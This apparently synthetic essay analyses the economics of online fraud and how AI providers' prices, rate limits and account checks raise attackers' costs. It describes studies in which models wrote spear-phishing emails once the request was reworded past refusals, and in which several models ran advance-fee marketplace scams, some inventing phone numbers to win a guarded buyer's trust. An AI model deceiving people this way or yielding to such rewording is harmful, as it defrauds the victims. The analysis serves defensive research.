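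George Akerlof showed in 1970 how such uncertainty can stop trade, using the example of defective used cars, or "lemons". Suppose that quality *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that a seller will accept any price above *q*, and that a buyer would pay up to 1.5 × *q* if the quality were visible. Both sides would gain from every sale. But at any price *P*, only sellers whose *q* is below *P* will offer their goods. The average quality on offer is then *P*/2, for which a buyer will pay at most three quarters of *P*, so nobody buys at any price.

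Underground markets didn't collapse completely, and Herley and Florêncio treat the cheating as a tax on each purchase. In their worked example, banks block 90% of card fraud, so a genuine number is worth $35 to the buyer. It sells for $3.50, and the buyer wants to double the money spent to make the risk worthwhile. If cheats sell a share *c* of the numbers, the buyer's profit per number is

$35 × (1 − *c*) − $3.50 = $3.50,

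which gives *c* = 0.8. Of the $3,500 that buyers spend on 1,000 numbers, the cheats collect $2,800 and the honest thieves $700. The 80% follows from assumed values and is not a measurement of how common cheating was. None of the studies the paper draws on had observed a single completed sale.

Criminals can avoid the "ripper tax", the money lost to cheats in underground markets, by dealing repeatedly with partners they know. Herley and Florêncio conclude that there are two tiers: organised groups that keep most of the profit and stay out of open markets, and newcomers who trade with strangers because they have no alternative. Newcomers can't freely join the upper tier because a group has no reason to share its profit with someone whose only skill is easy to find.

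The evidence for high margins in that tier is indirect. Researchers credited one gang with about half of all phishing attacks, and Storm's owners seem to have sent their own spam instead of renting the botnet out. Both suggest concentration, but neither shows what the groups earned, and by the paper's own account their activities are largely invisible. The cheating in open markets is much better documented.

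### Whom a small charge would remove

If most attackers earn little and a few earn a lot, a small charge can drive out most attackers while barely reducing victims' losses. Suppose that 900 amateurs take $500 a year each and ten groups take $5 million each. A charge that costs an amateur $600 a year would make all 900 unprofitable, but they account for less than 1% of the losses despite being 99% of the attackers. A group that used the service 100 times as much as an amateur would pay $60,000 a year, just over 1% of what it takes.

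Higher costs may not drive out even the amateurs. Herley and Florêncio expect organised groups to react to costs as any firm would, but they compare the lower tier to junior drug dealers, who accept low pay and high risk for a small chance of a large reward. Someone who already works at a loss in the hope of getting rich may put up with a slightly bigger loss. When such people do give up, others who have heard the same stories of large rewards take their place. The paper recommends publishing accurate figures on how little most of them earn, information that a charge on each attempt wouldn't give them.

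Removing amateurs would still have some value. An unskilled phisher who gets one password per million emails annoys as many people as a skilled one who gets a hundred. Amateurs steal little, but they probably cause most of the indirect cost, such as filtering, support calls and lost trust. A charge aimed at marginal attackers should be judged mainly on the nuisance it prevents.

### How a defence becomes a price

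Websites have long tried to stop criminals from opening accounts in bulk by asking new users to solve a CAPTCHA, typically a picture of distorted letters that people can read but software can't. Criminals responded by paying people to solve them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied this trade both as customers and as workers. For about five months they sent puzzles from 26 sources to eight solving services, normally one every five minutes. They also signed up as workers, but avoided solving any puzzles themselves by sending the ones they received back to the same service as paying customers.

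The services charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 solutions and mostly delivered what they promised. All but one got between 86% and 90% right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. This underground market works, and Herley and Florêncio's argument probably doesn't apply to it because a buyer learns at once whether a solution works and can start with a $1 order. Someone who buys a stolen card number, by contrast, can't tell how many others have bought it.

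Pay fell quickly as the services found workers in poorer countries.

| Date | Typical pay per 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
| 2007 | up to $10 |
| mid-2008 | $1.50 |
| mid-2009 | $1 |
| 2010 | 75 cents, for some workers 50 cents |

In this market, free entry eroded margins as the theory predicts, at least for the workers. But the owner of one mid-priced service told the researchers that half of his revenue was profit. Some services kept their prices higher by tying themselves to popular spamming software, until an independent programmer wrote an add-on that let customers of one such program use a service at a tenth of the price or less. Two of the eight services closed during the study, probably because rivals undercut them.

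In 2010, solving CAPTCHAs with software cost more than hiring people to solve them. Motoyama and colleagues suppose that a program costs $10,000 to write and reads 30% of CAPTCHAs correctly. Workers charged 50 cents per 1,000, so the program would pay for itself only after more than 65 million attempts, and the website would have changed its CAPTCHA long before then.

The journalist Brian Krebs concluded in Krebs on Security (2012) that CAPTCHAs would not prevent automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. Motoyama and colleagues agree that CAPTCHAs don't keep determined criminals out, but argue that they are better judged by how much they reduce the criminals' profit. A CAPTCHA adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each account, and how much that matters depends on how many emails the account sends before the website closes it. Motoyama and colleagues calculate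 that a spammer would need to send about 100 emails to recover the cost.

The same calculation works for ready-made accounts. Motoyama and colleagues mention that Gmail accounts typically sold for $8 per 1,000 until Google began requiring some new users to enter a code sent by text message, after which the accounts became hard to find at any price. This evidence is anecdotal, and a separate market for passing phone checks has since developed, but the $8 price can be compared with the $7.86 that Storm earned per million emails.

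| Emails sent before the account closes | Cost per million emails, CAPTCHA at $1 per 1,000 | Cost per million emails, account at $8 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $800 |
| 100 | $10 | $80 |
| 1,000 | $1 | $8 |
| 10,000 | 10 cents | 80 cents |

Closing accounts ten times faster raises the cost per attempt as much as making them ten times more expensive. The comparison with Storm presumably understates what the spammer earns, because email from a real webmail account gets past more filters than email from an infected home computer. But for any service that criminals reach through accounts, including a language model, the account cost per attempt is the price of the account divided by the number of attempts it allows before it is closed.

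A website can combine cheap and expensive checks. Google added a phone check by text message only after a new user had solved a CAPTCHA and something looked unusual, such as several sign-ups from one internet address. Most honest users never saw the phone check, while bulk buyers soon ran into it.

The owner who spoke to the researchers also said that five to ten of his thousands of customers produced 75% of the traffic. This is one man's account and concerns volume, not profit, but it fits the picture of two tiers. It also means that a price rise steep enough to drive away all the small customers would have left him with three quarters of his traffic.

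### What criminals pay for AI

Language models have a similar underground trade. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), the security company Rapid7's survey of underground offers, describes subscriptions to chatbots advertised as answering anything. Prices start at a few dozen dollars and can reach thousands for systems sold as professional. FraudGPT, one of the first, appeared in 2023 at a few hundred dollars a month. Rapid7 warns that these prices are volatile and only indicative.

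Few of these services appear to have their own model. Most resell an ordinary commercial or open-weight model under a new name, and some are scams. Rapid7 doesn't estimate how many services fall into each group. The creator of the best-known brand, WormGPT, shut it down in August 2023, and other sellers have since used the name for products that share none of its code. This trade meets the conditions for a market for lemons, because buyers can't inspect the model behind the chat window and sellers with bad reputations can return under another name.

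The subscriptions look expensive next to ordinary access. At OpenAI's list prices, $30 buys about 3,000 short messages from GPT-6 Astra, or 300,000 from GPT-6 Luna. Buyers pay more in the hope that the seller won't refuse their requests or close their accounts. Mainstream providers' refusals and bans have therefore already put a price on misuse, much as the CAPTCHA did for sign-ups. The size of that price is unclear, because an advertisement doesn't show that anyone bought the subscription, and part of what buyers pay goes to sellers who cheat them.

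Many criminals don't pay the token price. According to Rapid7, free tools and stolen access to legitimate services are often the default at the bottom of the market, and forums offer stolen AI accounts for resale. The account's owner pays for the thief's usage, just as the owners of infected computers paid for the clicks generated by the ZeroAccess botnet. A higher token price would raise costs for resellers who buy access legitimately, but it would only make a stolen account's credit run out sooner.

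## What an AI-assisted fraud attempt costs and earns

Tokens are a small part of the cost even for criminals who pay for them. In frauds that need a conversation, the largest expense has usually been the time of the person talking to the victim. Whether a charge on model use would deter anyone depends on how much of that labour a model saves and how much money each attempt brings in.

### Why an implausible story can pay

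In the classic advance-fee email, a stranger claims to have access to a hidden fortune and offers the recipient a share, but asks for fees first. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looked at a website that collects such emails. The money supposedly came from Nigeria in 51% of them, and from another West African country in a further 34%. Oddly, the senders lie about everything else but name the one country that many people associate with this scam.

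Herley argues that scammers tell ridiculous stories because a believable one would bring in too many replies. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes up the scammer's time, and most people who reply realize it is a scam before they pay. A ridiculous story puts those people off at the start, so the few who still reply are unusually likely to pay.

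Let *d* be the share of people who would pay if the fraudster worked on them, *G* the net gain from each of those people, and *C* the cost of working on somebody who never pays. Working on everybody is profitable if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

This is the break-even condition *p* × *R* > *C*, with *d* as the conversion rate and *G* + *C* as the revenue per victim. If one person in 100 would pay, the gain from that person must exceed 99 times the cost of a failure.

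A fraudster who would lose money by working on everybody has to choose whom to target. Herley assumes that fraudsters can rank people, imperfectly, by how promising they look. In the main example, given one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, the fraudster picks the right one nine times in ten. The most profitable strategy is to work down the ranking until the next person is no longer worth the effort. If a success brings in nine times the cost of a failure, this strategy reaches 82% of the people who would pay when they are one in ten of the population, but only 34% when they are one in 100. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces the number of actual victims by a factor of 24.

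Herley had no data on what these fraudsters earned or how long they spent on each reply. Some of them may simply have copied one another's emails. But whatever the reason the emails mention Nigeria, people who reply and never pay take up the fraudsters' time.

### When a conversation costs almost nothing

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that language models would remove this cost, so that a single fraudster could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, in any language. The compound workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed up to 2025 had not yet seen anyone automate a whole conversation, but Herley's method can show what would happen if someone did.

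Suppose 10,000 people might answer an email, 100 of them would eventually pay, and each of those 100 is worth $1,000 to the fraudster. Suppose also that the fraudster ranks people as accurately as the one in Herley's example.

| Cost of a failed conversation | Victims | Conversations with people who never pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 36 | 148 | $21,000 |
| $20 | 70 | 987 | $50,000 |
| $1 | 99 | 6,378 | $92,000 |
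| 1 cent | 100 | 9,882 | $100,000 |

When an attempt costs one cent, an attacker has hardly any reason to turn people away or to open with an implausible story. Nearly three times as many people lose money as when an attempt costs $100, and thousands of others receive messages that would not have been worth sending at the higher cost.

The table also shows that raising the cost of a conversation from one cent to $20 would spare 30 of the 100 victims, because the fraudster would stop pursuing the less promising ones. A simple break-even test would miss this effect, since the fraud is profitable in every row. A charge below the break-even threshold can therefore reduce the number of attempts and victims, but it has to be large. A charge that brought the cost to $1, a hundred times the original, would spare only one or two people.

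Cheap conversation also means a fraudster needs less money to start. In another of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds. A beginner with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At one cent each, 500 attempts cost $5. A charge per attempt would bring back some of that risk, mainly for beginners, since an organised group can fund a long run of failures.

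Wasting fraudsters' time with people who only pretend to be interested becomes a less useful defence as conversations get cheaper. Herley recommended this tactic, which volunteers known as scambaiters already carried out by hand, and programs can now do it too. SC Media's *Black Hat, Phishing, AI benefits/risks* describes a system of AI personas that followed more than 1,000 conversations with fraudsters, which lasted seven or eight days on average. A week of wasted messages is expensive for the fraudster if a person writes them, but may cost only a few cents if a cheap model does.

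### A phishing email written for one person

Spear phishing emails are written for a particular person, which makes them more convincing than mass mailings, but they used to require research on every target. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model does this work and estimated what it would earn.

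The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or a donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers told them only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing. They assigned each person at random to one of four kinds of email and counted who clicked the link, which led only to a survey.

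| Email | Clicked | Human time per email assumed in the profit estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% | 15 minutes |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% | 1 minute |
| AI with human corrections | 56% | 4 minutes 24 seconds |

For the two AI groups, a program searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, which was accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases. A second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote an email based on the profile. The researchers did the same work by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "email".

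With about 25 people per group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 35% to 70%. The match between the AI and the experts also depends partly on an accident. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link appeared in an unintended expanded form, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked it, compared with five of the other 13. The experiment shows that automated spear phishing can work far better than ordinary spam, but not that it works exactly as well as spear phishing by experts.

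To estimate revenue per email, Heiding and colleagues multiply the click rate by the share of clicks that end in a payment and by $136, an industry estimate of what a successful phish brings in. The cost per email is the attacker's time at an hourly wage, plus four cents for the model and one cent for internet domains, which attackers have to replace as spam filters start blocking them. The paper's cost formula has a minus sign between labour and the other costs, but its table of profits makes sense only if the costs are added.

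Heiding and colleagues take $2.25 an hour as the global average wage, so one minute of labour costs 3.75 cents and the whole email costs 8.75 cents. Nobody has measured how many clicks on phishing links end in a payment, so they use three values from online retail.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks that end in payment | 0.6% | 2.35% | 7.9% |
| Emails that end in payment | 1 in 310 | 1 in 79 | 1 in 24 |
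| Expected revenue per email | $0.44 | $1.72 | $5.78 |
| Margin per email | $0.35 | $1.63 | $5.69 |
| Model cost at which the margin is nil | $0.39 | $1.67 | $5.73 |
| Increase over the present 4 cents | 10 times | 42 times | 143 times |

A provider that raised its general prices by a factor of 42 would lose its honest customers. Human labour also limits what a charge could achieve, because an expert's email costs about $1.14 at the same wage and brings in about as much as the AI's. At the medium rate, an attacker facing a charge of much more than a dollar would earn more by going back to human-written emails than by stopping.

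The attacker's wage matters as much as the price of the model. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, the single minute of labour costs 58 cents. Once that labour is counted, automated phishing loses 19 cents per email at the low rate, even without any charge, but earns $1.09 at the medium rate and $5.15 at the high rate. An ordinary American job would therefore pay better only if very few clicks led to a payment, while somebody on the global average wage would make money at all three rates.

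The four-cent figure includes the web research. Writing an email from material the attacker already has is much cheaper. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five models write 17,916 emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people, and put the cost at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email. The token prices they list imply a higher cost of about 1.2 cents for GPT-4, one of the more expensive models in the study, which is still less than a third of Heiding and colleagues' figure.

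These lower costs hardly affect the attacker's profit. If the model cost 0.3 cents instead of four, the margin at the medium rate would rise from $1.63 to $1.67, but the price increase needed to remove that margin would rise from 42 times to more than 550 times. A charge is easier to judge in cents per attempt than as a multiple of the token price, because the multiple needed to remove the margin grows whenever models get cheaper, even if fraud is no more profitable.

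### The cost of building the tool

An attacker also has to build the system that finds targets, writes the emails and tracks the results. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this takes 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour, or $16,120. Dividing this cost by the margin per email gives the number of people an attacker must target to break even.

Coding assistants may have made such tools far cheaper to build since then. The table shows what would happen if that cost fell a hundredfold, and if a provider then added a charge of 30 cents per email.

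| Clicks that end in payment | Targets needed, tool costs $16,120 | Targets needed, tool costs $161 | Tool costs $161, charge of 30 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.6%) | 45,860 | 459 | 3,130 |
| Medium (2.35%) | 9,878 | 99 | 121 |
| High (7.9%) | 2,832 | 28 | 30 |

At the original development cost, the fraud is profitable only for an attacker with thousands of targets, but at $161 one company's staff directory may be enough. The original cost kept small operators out without any action by providers, and replacing that barrier would take a substantial charge per email. A charge of thirty cents is enough only at the low rate, where it takes up most of the margin. At the other two rates, the attacker needs only a few more targets.

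### How far to trust the phishing estimates

The costs in this calculation are fairly well known. The revenue is not, and the answer depends mostly on the revenue.

The three payment rates come from legitimate websites. The low one is the share of visitors who become customers in real estate, and the high one is the share in food and drink. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the rates for crime may be different, and the Storm experiment suggests that they can be lower. One in 376 visits (0.27%) to the copied pharmacy led to an attempted purchase, less than half the low rate. If phishing links did no better, each email would earn 19 cents, and a fourfold increase in the cost of the model would make the fraud unprofitable. This is only a rough check, because buying pills and typing in a password are different decisions.

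The participants were volunteers who had told the researchers where they worked and expected emails, so they were probably more willing to click than strangers would be. Spam filters would also block more of a criminal's emails than those of a research team sending ten at a time. If only a tenth as many people clicked, the attacker would lose money at the low rate, and the fraud would become unprofitable at the medium rate once the model cost three times as much and at the high rate once it cost 13 times as much. The study's rates also look high compared with Herley and Florêncio's estimate that phishers obtain a password from about 0.37% of web users in a whole year, since even the low rate implies that 0.32% of targets lose money to a single email.

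As the researchers point out, the estimate also leaves out the work that follows a click, which includes using the password, emptying the account and moving the money. If that work took half an hour per click at $2.25 an hour, the average cost would rise by 61 cents per email. This would make the fraud unprofitable at the low rate and reduce the margin at the medium rate to about $1.03.

Another assumption exaggerates the difference between AI and older methods. The researchers charge 15 minutes of labour to every email in the spam group, although an attacker can write one text and send it to thousands of people. On their figures, the attacker loses 21 cents per email at the medium rate and the lower wage. If the attacker wrote the text once and sent it to 1,000 people, each email would cost about one cent and earn 37 cents. Identical emails are easier to filter, so the real earnings are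 probably lower. But the claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable rests on a comparison that overstates the cost of manual phishing.

### A marketplace fraud run by a model

AI can save a phishing attacker research and writing, and it can also hold the conversation that leads to the payment. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a study for the security company F-Secure, tested whether ten current models would hold that conversation in a common fraud on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. The seller offers an item for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers the item.

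Squire instructed each model to play a seller of free patio furniture who wants the buyer to send $70 for delivery, or $35 upfront and $35 on arrival if the buyer hesitates. The instructions did not mention a scam and used no tricks to get around the model's safeguards. The same model, in a separate chat history, played one of four buyers. One was credulous, two wanted some reassurance about the terms, and the most guarded would pay only a seller who seemed traceable, for instance through a full name or phone number.

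The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations, typically by the third turn. Grok refused to play the seller in all 120 of its conversations. Muse played the seller in only 65, and in most of the others it warned the buyer. The other eight models played the seller in almost every conversation. When a model played the seller, the three easier buyers paid 87 to 92% of the time and the guarded buyer paid 21% of the time. Some models overcame the guarded buyer's doubts by inventing an identity. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 conversations with the guarded buyer, who paid in all 16.

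All 1,200 conversations cost at most $18.12, including the buyer's side, which a criminal wouldn't pay for. Dividing the cost of one conversation by the fee gives the payment rate at which the fees just cover the cost of the tokens.

| Model | Cost per conversation, both sides | Cost per payment, both sides | Break-even payment rate at $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents | 1 in 35,000 |
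| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 cents | 0.4 cents | 1 in 8,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.7 cents | 2.6 cents | 1 in 2,100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8 cents | 13.3 cents | 1 in 1,250 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 4.1 cents | 5.4 cents | 1 in 850 |

Two other models, Nemotron and Qwen, also cost less than half a cent per payment. With a $70 fee, the fraud would break even at half the payment rate. The true break-even rates are even lower because the seller's side alone costs less than the amounts shown.

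Opus cost the most per payment largely because it usually gave up the fraud. In 88 of its 113 played conversations, it agreed that the buyer would pay nothing until delivery. This protected the buyer without an outright refusal, so a count of refusals would not have included it. But it does little to protect buyers from a fraudster who can choose the model, because even 13 cents is a tiny part of a $35 fee, and several cheaper models did not pose this problem.

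Squire warns against comparing these payment rates with those of real people. The buyers were models instructed to want the furniture and to pay once they had the right reassurance, and they knew they were in a simulation. One model played both sides, so a high rate may reflect an easy buyer more than a skilled seller. The conclusion about token costs doesn't depend on realistic rates, though. Buyers paid in 61% of the simulated conversations, and even if real buyers were 5,000 times less likely to pay, the fees would still cover the cost of the tokens on GLM.

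To remove the attacker's profit, a provider would have to charge about as much per conversation as real conversations earn, which nobody has measured. If one conversation in 100 ended in a $35 payment, the average conversation would earn 35 cents, almost 90 times what it costs on GLM. If one in 1,000 did, the average would be 3.5 cents, and a charge of about three cents would be enough.

### Costs outside the conversation

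The experiment covers only the chat. A real fraudster also needs a marketplace account that survives moderation, a listing, and a payment account to move the money. These can easily cost more than the conversation. The scam compounds paid at least $70 for a social media or dating profile. If a marketplace profile cost $70 and lasted for 200 conversations before the site closed it, it would add 35 cents to the cost of each. At a $35 fee, one conversation in 100 would have to succeed just to pay for the profile. The price and lifetime of an account therefore affect whether this fraud is profitable far more than the price of tokens does.

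Delivery has a similar role in phishing. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that because generated text is so cheap, the main difficulty for attackers is again getting emails past spam filters. They did not test delivery. They sent no emails to the people whose posts they used, so their study doesn't show how many recipients would have seen the emails or lost money. Instead, they asked 70 paid participants to rate either generated or real phishing emails. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the generated emails scored 2.75 and the real ones 4.44. Participants found the generated emails no more suspicious than ordinary business emails.

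Longer frauds also use far more tokens. Squire's simulated buyers usually paid by the third turn, while the conversations in the SC Media article lasted about a week. Because the program resends the history with each message, the cost rises roughly with the square of the number of messages. Suppose a romance fraud takes 500 replies and each exchange adds 60 tokens to the history. By the end, the program has sent about 7.5 million tokens to the model. At list prices, the conversation costs about 76 cents on the small GPT-6 Luna and $76 on GPT-6 Astra, before any discount for repeated input. Paying a person $2.25 an hour to write the same 500 replies, at one minute each, costs about $19.

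This may explain why insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were cheaper than automation. Even workers paid an ordinary wage can be cheaper than an expensive model, but not if the fraudster uses a cheap model or a program that sends a short summary instead of the full conversation history. Token prices therefore matter more for long conversations than for phishing emails or short marketplace chats, but only if the fraudster needs an expensive model.

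### What the models add to a fraudster's knowledge

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that they gave fraudsters little useful help. The study, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, seems at first to contradict Squire's results.

The researchers worked with police and policy experts to write requests for three crimes: romance fraud, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. Each test consisted of 12 requests that followed the crime from planning to avoiding detection and finding more victims. Some versions stated the criminal purpose, while others asked for the same information under a harmless pretext, such as preparing a presentation on security. Another model graded the responses on a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could carry out the task almost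 by itself).

In 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2 for practical use, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. That share rose to 22.5% for two open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. A harmless pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points. Model size had no clear effect, and the most helpful model was a version of Llama with only eight billion parameters and no safeguards.

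*An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the AI Security Institute's short summary of the study, attributes the useful responses almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. But the two retrained models made up only two of about 30 model settings, so if each setting had the same number of tests, they produced only about a quarter of the useful responses. The rest came from models that still had their makers' safeguards.

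The two studies measure different kinds of help. Mai and colleagues asked whether a model gives a criminal information that a web search wouldn't, while Squire had a model do the criminal's work. Somebody who already runs a marketplace fraud doesn't need it explained, but could save a great deal by no longer typing the messages. A model can therefore make each attempt much cheaper even if the fraudster learns almost nothing from it. Mai and colleagues cite research with a related criticism, that such tests measure what models can do but not how much the models reduce costs.

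Their results also cover only 2025 models and fairly unskilled misuse. The researchers did not test images, audio or video, and they used only simple methods to get around safeguards. They relied on experts' intuition to estimate what a web search would have found, rather than running the searches.

Refusals raise a fraudster's costs, but little of the increase comes from tokens. The overall rate of 5.6% suggests that a fraudster would need about 18 requests on average to get usable text. At one cent each, those requests would cost 18 cents, for a template that might serve for thousands of messages. This estimate treats the requests as independent, but a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. Repeated requests also give the provider more chances to notice the account and close it, and replacing the account can cost far more than the tokens.

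## How prices, rate limits and identity checks add to the cost of an attempt

Attackers who use a provider's model pay for tokens on every attempt and for a new account whenever the provider closes the old one. Together these add

*k* × *w* + *A* / *N*

to the cost per attempt. Here *k* is the number of tokens one attempt uses and *w* is the price of a token. *A* is the account price, meaning whatever the attacker spends to get one usable account: a phone number, an identity document, or prepaid credit that goes to waste when the account closes. *N* is the number of attempts the attacker makes before that happens. Input and output tokens have different prices, so in practice *k* × *w* is the sum of two such products.

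Suppose an attempt consists of one short message that costs 0.01 cents to write, and a 26-cent account lasts for 100 attempts. The provider then adds 0.27 cents to the cost of each attempt, including 0.26 cents for the account. Doubling the token price would raise the total to 0.28 cents, while closing accounts after 50 attempts would raise it to 0.53 cents.

*N* is the number of approaches to victims, not the number of requests to the model. An attacker who asks for one template and mails it to 10,000 people has made 10,000 attempts with a single request. Even if the provider then closes the attacker's 26-cent account, the account adds only 0.0026 cents to the cost of each attempt. The formula therefore matters mainly for frauds in which the model writes something new for each target, such as researched emails and conversations.

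### Price

A higher token price raises *w*, but token prices have fallen recently. The table shows the cost of a 100-word message written from about 300 tokens of instructions.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | $60 / $60 | 2.6 cents |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | 0.1 cents |
| July 2026, before a price cut | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | 0.11 cents |
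| July 2026, after the cut | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 0.02 cents |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.01 cents |

The GPT-3 price comes from the billing software company Metronome, and the Haiku 4.5 price from Anthropic's October 2025 price list. Anthropic's *Pricing* now lists Haiku 5.5 at a tenth of the Haiku 4.5 price. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July cut to more efficient models and software. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Luna matched the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, so the lower prices don't just reflect weaker models.

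In 2020, any fraud that needed a new message for each target and earned less than 2.6 cents per target would have lost money on the token price alone. That threshold is now a hundredth of a cent. The July cut made little difference to fraud because it saved an attacker less than a tenth of a cent per message.

Discounts lower the price further. OpenAI and Anthropic both halve it for work submitted in batches, which suits an attacker who needs 50,000 emails by the next day. OpenAI also charges a tenth of the input price for text it has recently processed. If this discount applied to the whole chat history, a romance fraud of 500 replies would cost about 9 cents on GPT-6 Luna instead of 76. Real conversations would save less. Anthropic, for example, stores the text for five minutes or an hour, so the attacker pays the full rate again if the victim replies the next morning.

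Speech costs much more than text. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for its GPT-Live voice model, plus the use of any other model behind it, so a ten-minute call costs at least 50 cents. Price is therefore a real part of the cost per attempt, and doubling it would use up a noticeable share of the revenue from a phone fraud that rarely succeeds.

Raising the price of text generation affects honest customers much more than fraudsters, because honest customers use far more tokens. Anthropic's price list includes a worked example of a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens, about 150 times as many as the short message. That session would cost 1.25 cents on GPT-6 Luna. To add one cent to the cost of a fraudulent message, OpenAI would have to raise Luna's price about a hundredfold, and the programmer would then pay an extra $1.29. Fraudsters on free tiers, flat subscriptions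 or stolen accounts would pay nothing extra.

### Rate limits

A rate limit forces an attacker to buy more accounts if they want more volume than one account allows. If the provider allows *r* attempts a day and an account survives for *L* days, the account can make *N* = *r* × *L* attempts, and its cost *A* adds *A* / (*r* × *L*) to each. For a 26-cent account that survives for ten days, a limit of 100 attempts a day adds 0.026 cents per attempt, and a limit of ten a day adds 0.26 cents.

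A tighter rate limit raises the cost per attempt only if accounts close after a certain time, for instance because a victim complains or another company passes on a lead. If the provider's software instead closes an account once it has seen 500 suspicious messages, *N*, the number of attempts per account, is 500 whatever the limit. The account lasts ten days under a limit of 50 messages a day and one day under a limit of 500, but the attacker gets 500 attempts for the same money either way. The tighter limit still forces the attacker to run more accounts at once to send the same number of messages a day, which gives the provider a pattern to look for.

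The limits on API customers are too generous to affect text fraud. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists protection against misuse as the first reason for the limits, yet a customer who has bought $5 of credit can send 5,000 requests and use 2 million GPT-6 Luna tokens a minute, enough for about 4,600 short messages. At that rate, the customer would reach the $500 monthly spending cap after 19 hours and 5 million messages. On the lowest standard tier in Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Haiku 5.5 can write about 3,000 such messages a minute. Both companies also restrict how fast usage can grow, but OpenAI's rule of thumb starts at a million input tokens a minute, far more than most frauds need.

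Providers could set lower limits, as they already do for consumer accounts. Suppose a scam compound worker sends 720 replies a day and a subscription allows 240. The worker then needs three subscriptions, and at $20 a month each, the extra two add about 0.2 cents per reply. The same limit would irritate honest subscribers who write a lot, and one who sent as many replies as the worker would also pay an extra $40 a month.

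OpenAI advises developers who build products on its models to set a usage limit for each user, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. It also advises them to reserve bulk processing and automated social media posting for customers they trust. A review inconveniences honest heavy users slightly but may get a fraudster's account closed. In the formula, that lowers *N* for fraudsters while leaving it almost unchanged for everyone else.

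### What the largest providers ask of a new customer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sort API customers into tiers, each with a monthly spending cap, but they set different requirements for moving to a higher tier.

| Provider | Condition for each paid tier | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5, $100 and $500 of credit bought in total | $500, $5,000 and $200,000 |
| Anthropic | usage history and account standing | $500, $1,000 and $200,000 |
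| Google | a billing account; $100 paid and 3 days; $1,000 paid and 30 days | $250, $2,000 and $20,000 to over $100,000 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ask for money in advance. OpenAI's API stops working when the prepaid credit runs out, as the company's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains. Anthropic's API customers also buy credit first, according to Chiba (2025) in *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits*. Anthropic also requires prepayment from subscribers who want to go beyond their plan's limits. Google asks customers to link a billing account and prepay before they enter the paid tiers. It offers payment in arrears only to customers on higher tiers with a consistent payment history, according to its *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend*.

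The tiers in Google's table include waiting periods that an attacker can't pay to shorten. An account that Google closes within three weeks never reaches the top tier. However, Google has lowered the spending required for upgrades and made them automatic, because it also wants honest customers to grow quickly (*Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*).

Anthropic now raises rate limits based on an account's history instead of its credit purchases. In June 2025, customers reached the second tier once they had bought $40 of credit. Now no deposit or purchase moves an account up, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*. New organisations may start in an "Evaluation" tier with unpublished limits below the standard ones, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. These limits rise automatically as the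 organisation builds up a record, so an attacker could wait for higher ones, but each new account starts again at the bottom. Low starting limits therefore restrict an attacker more when accounts are closed often.

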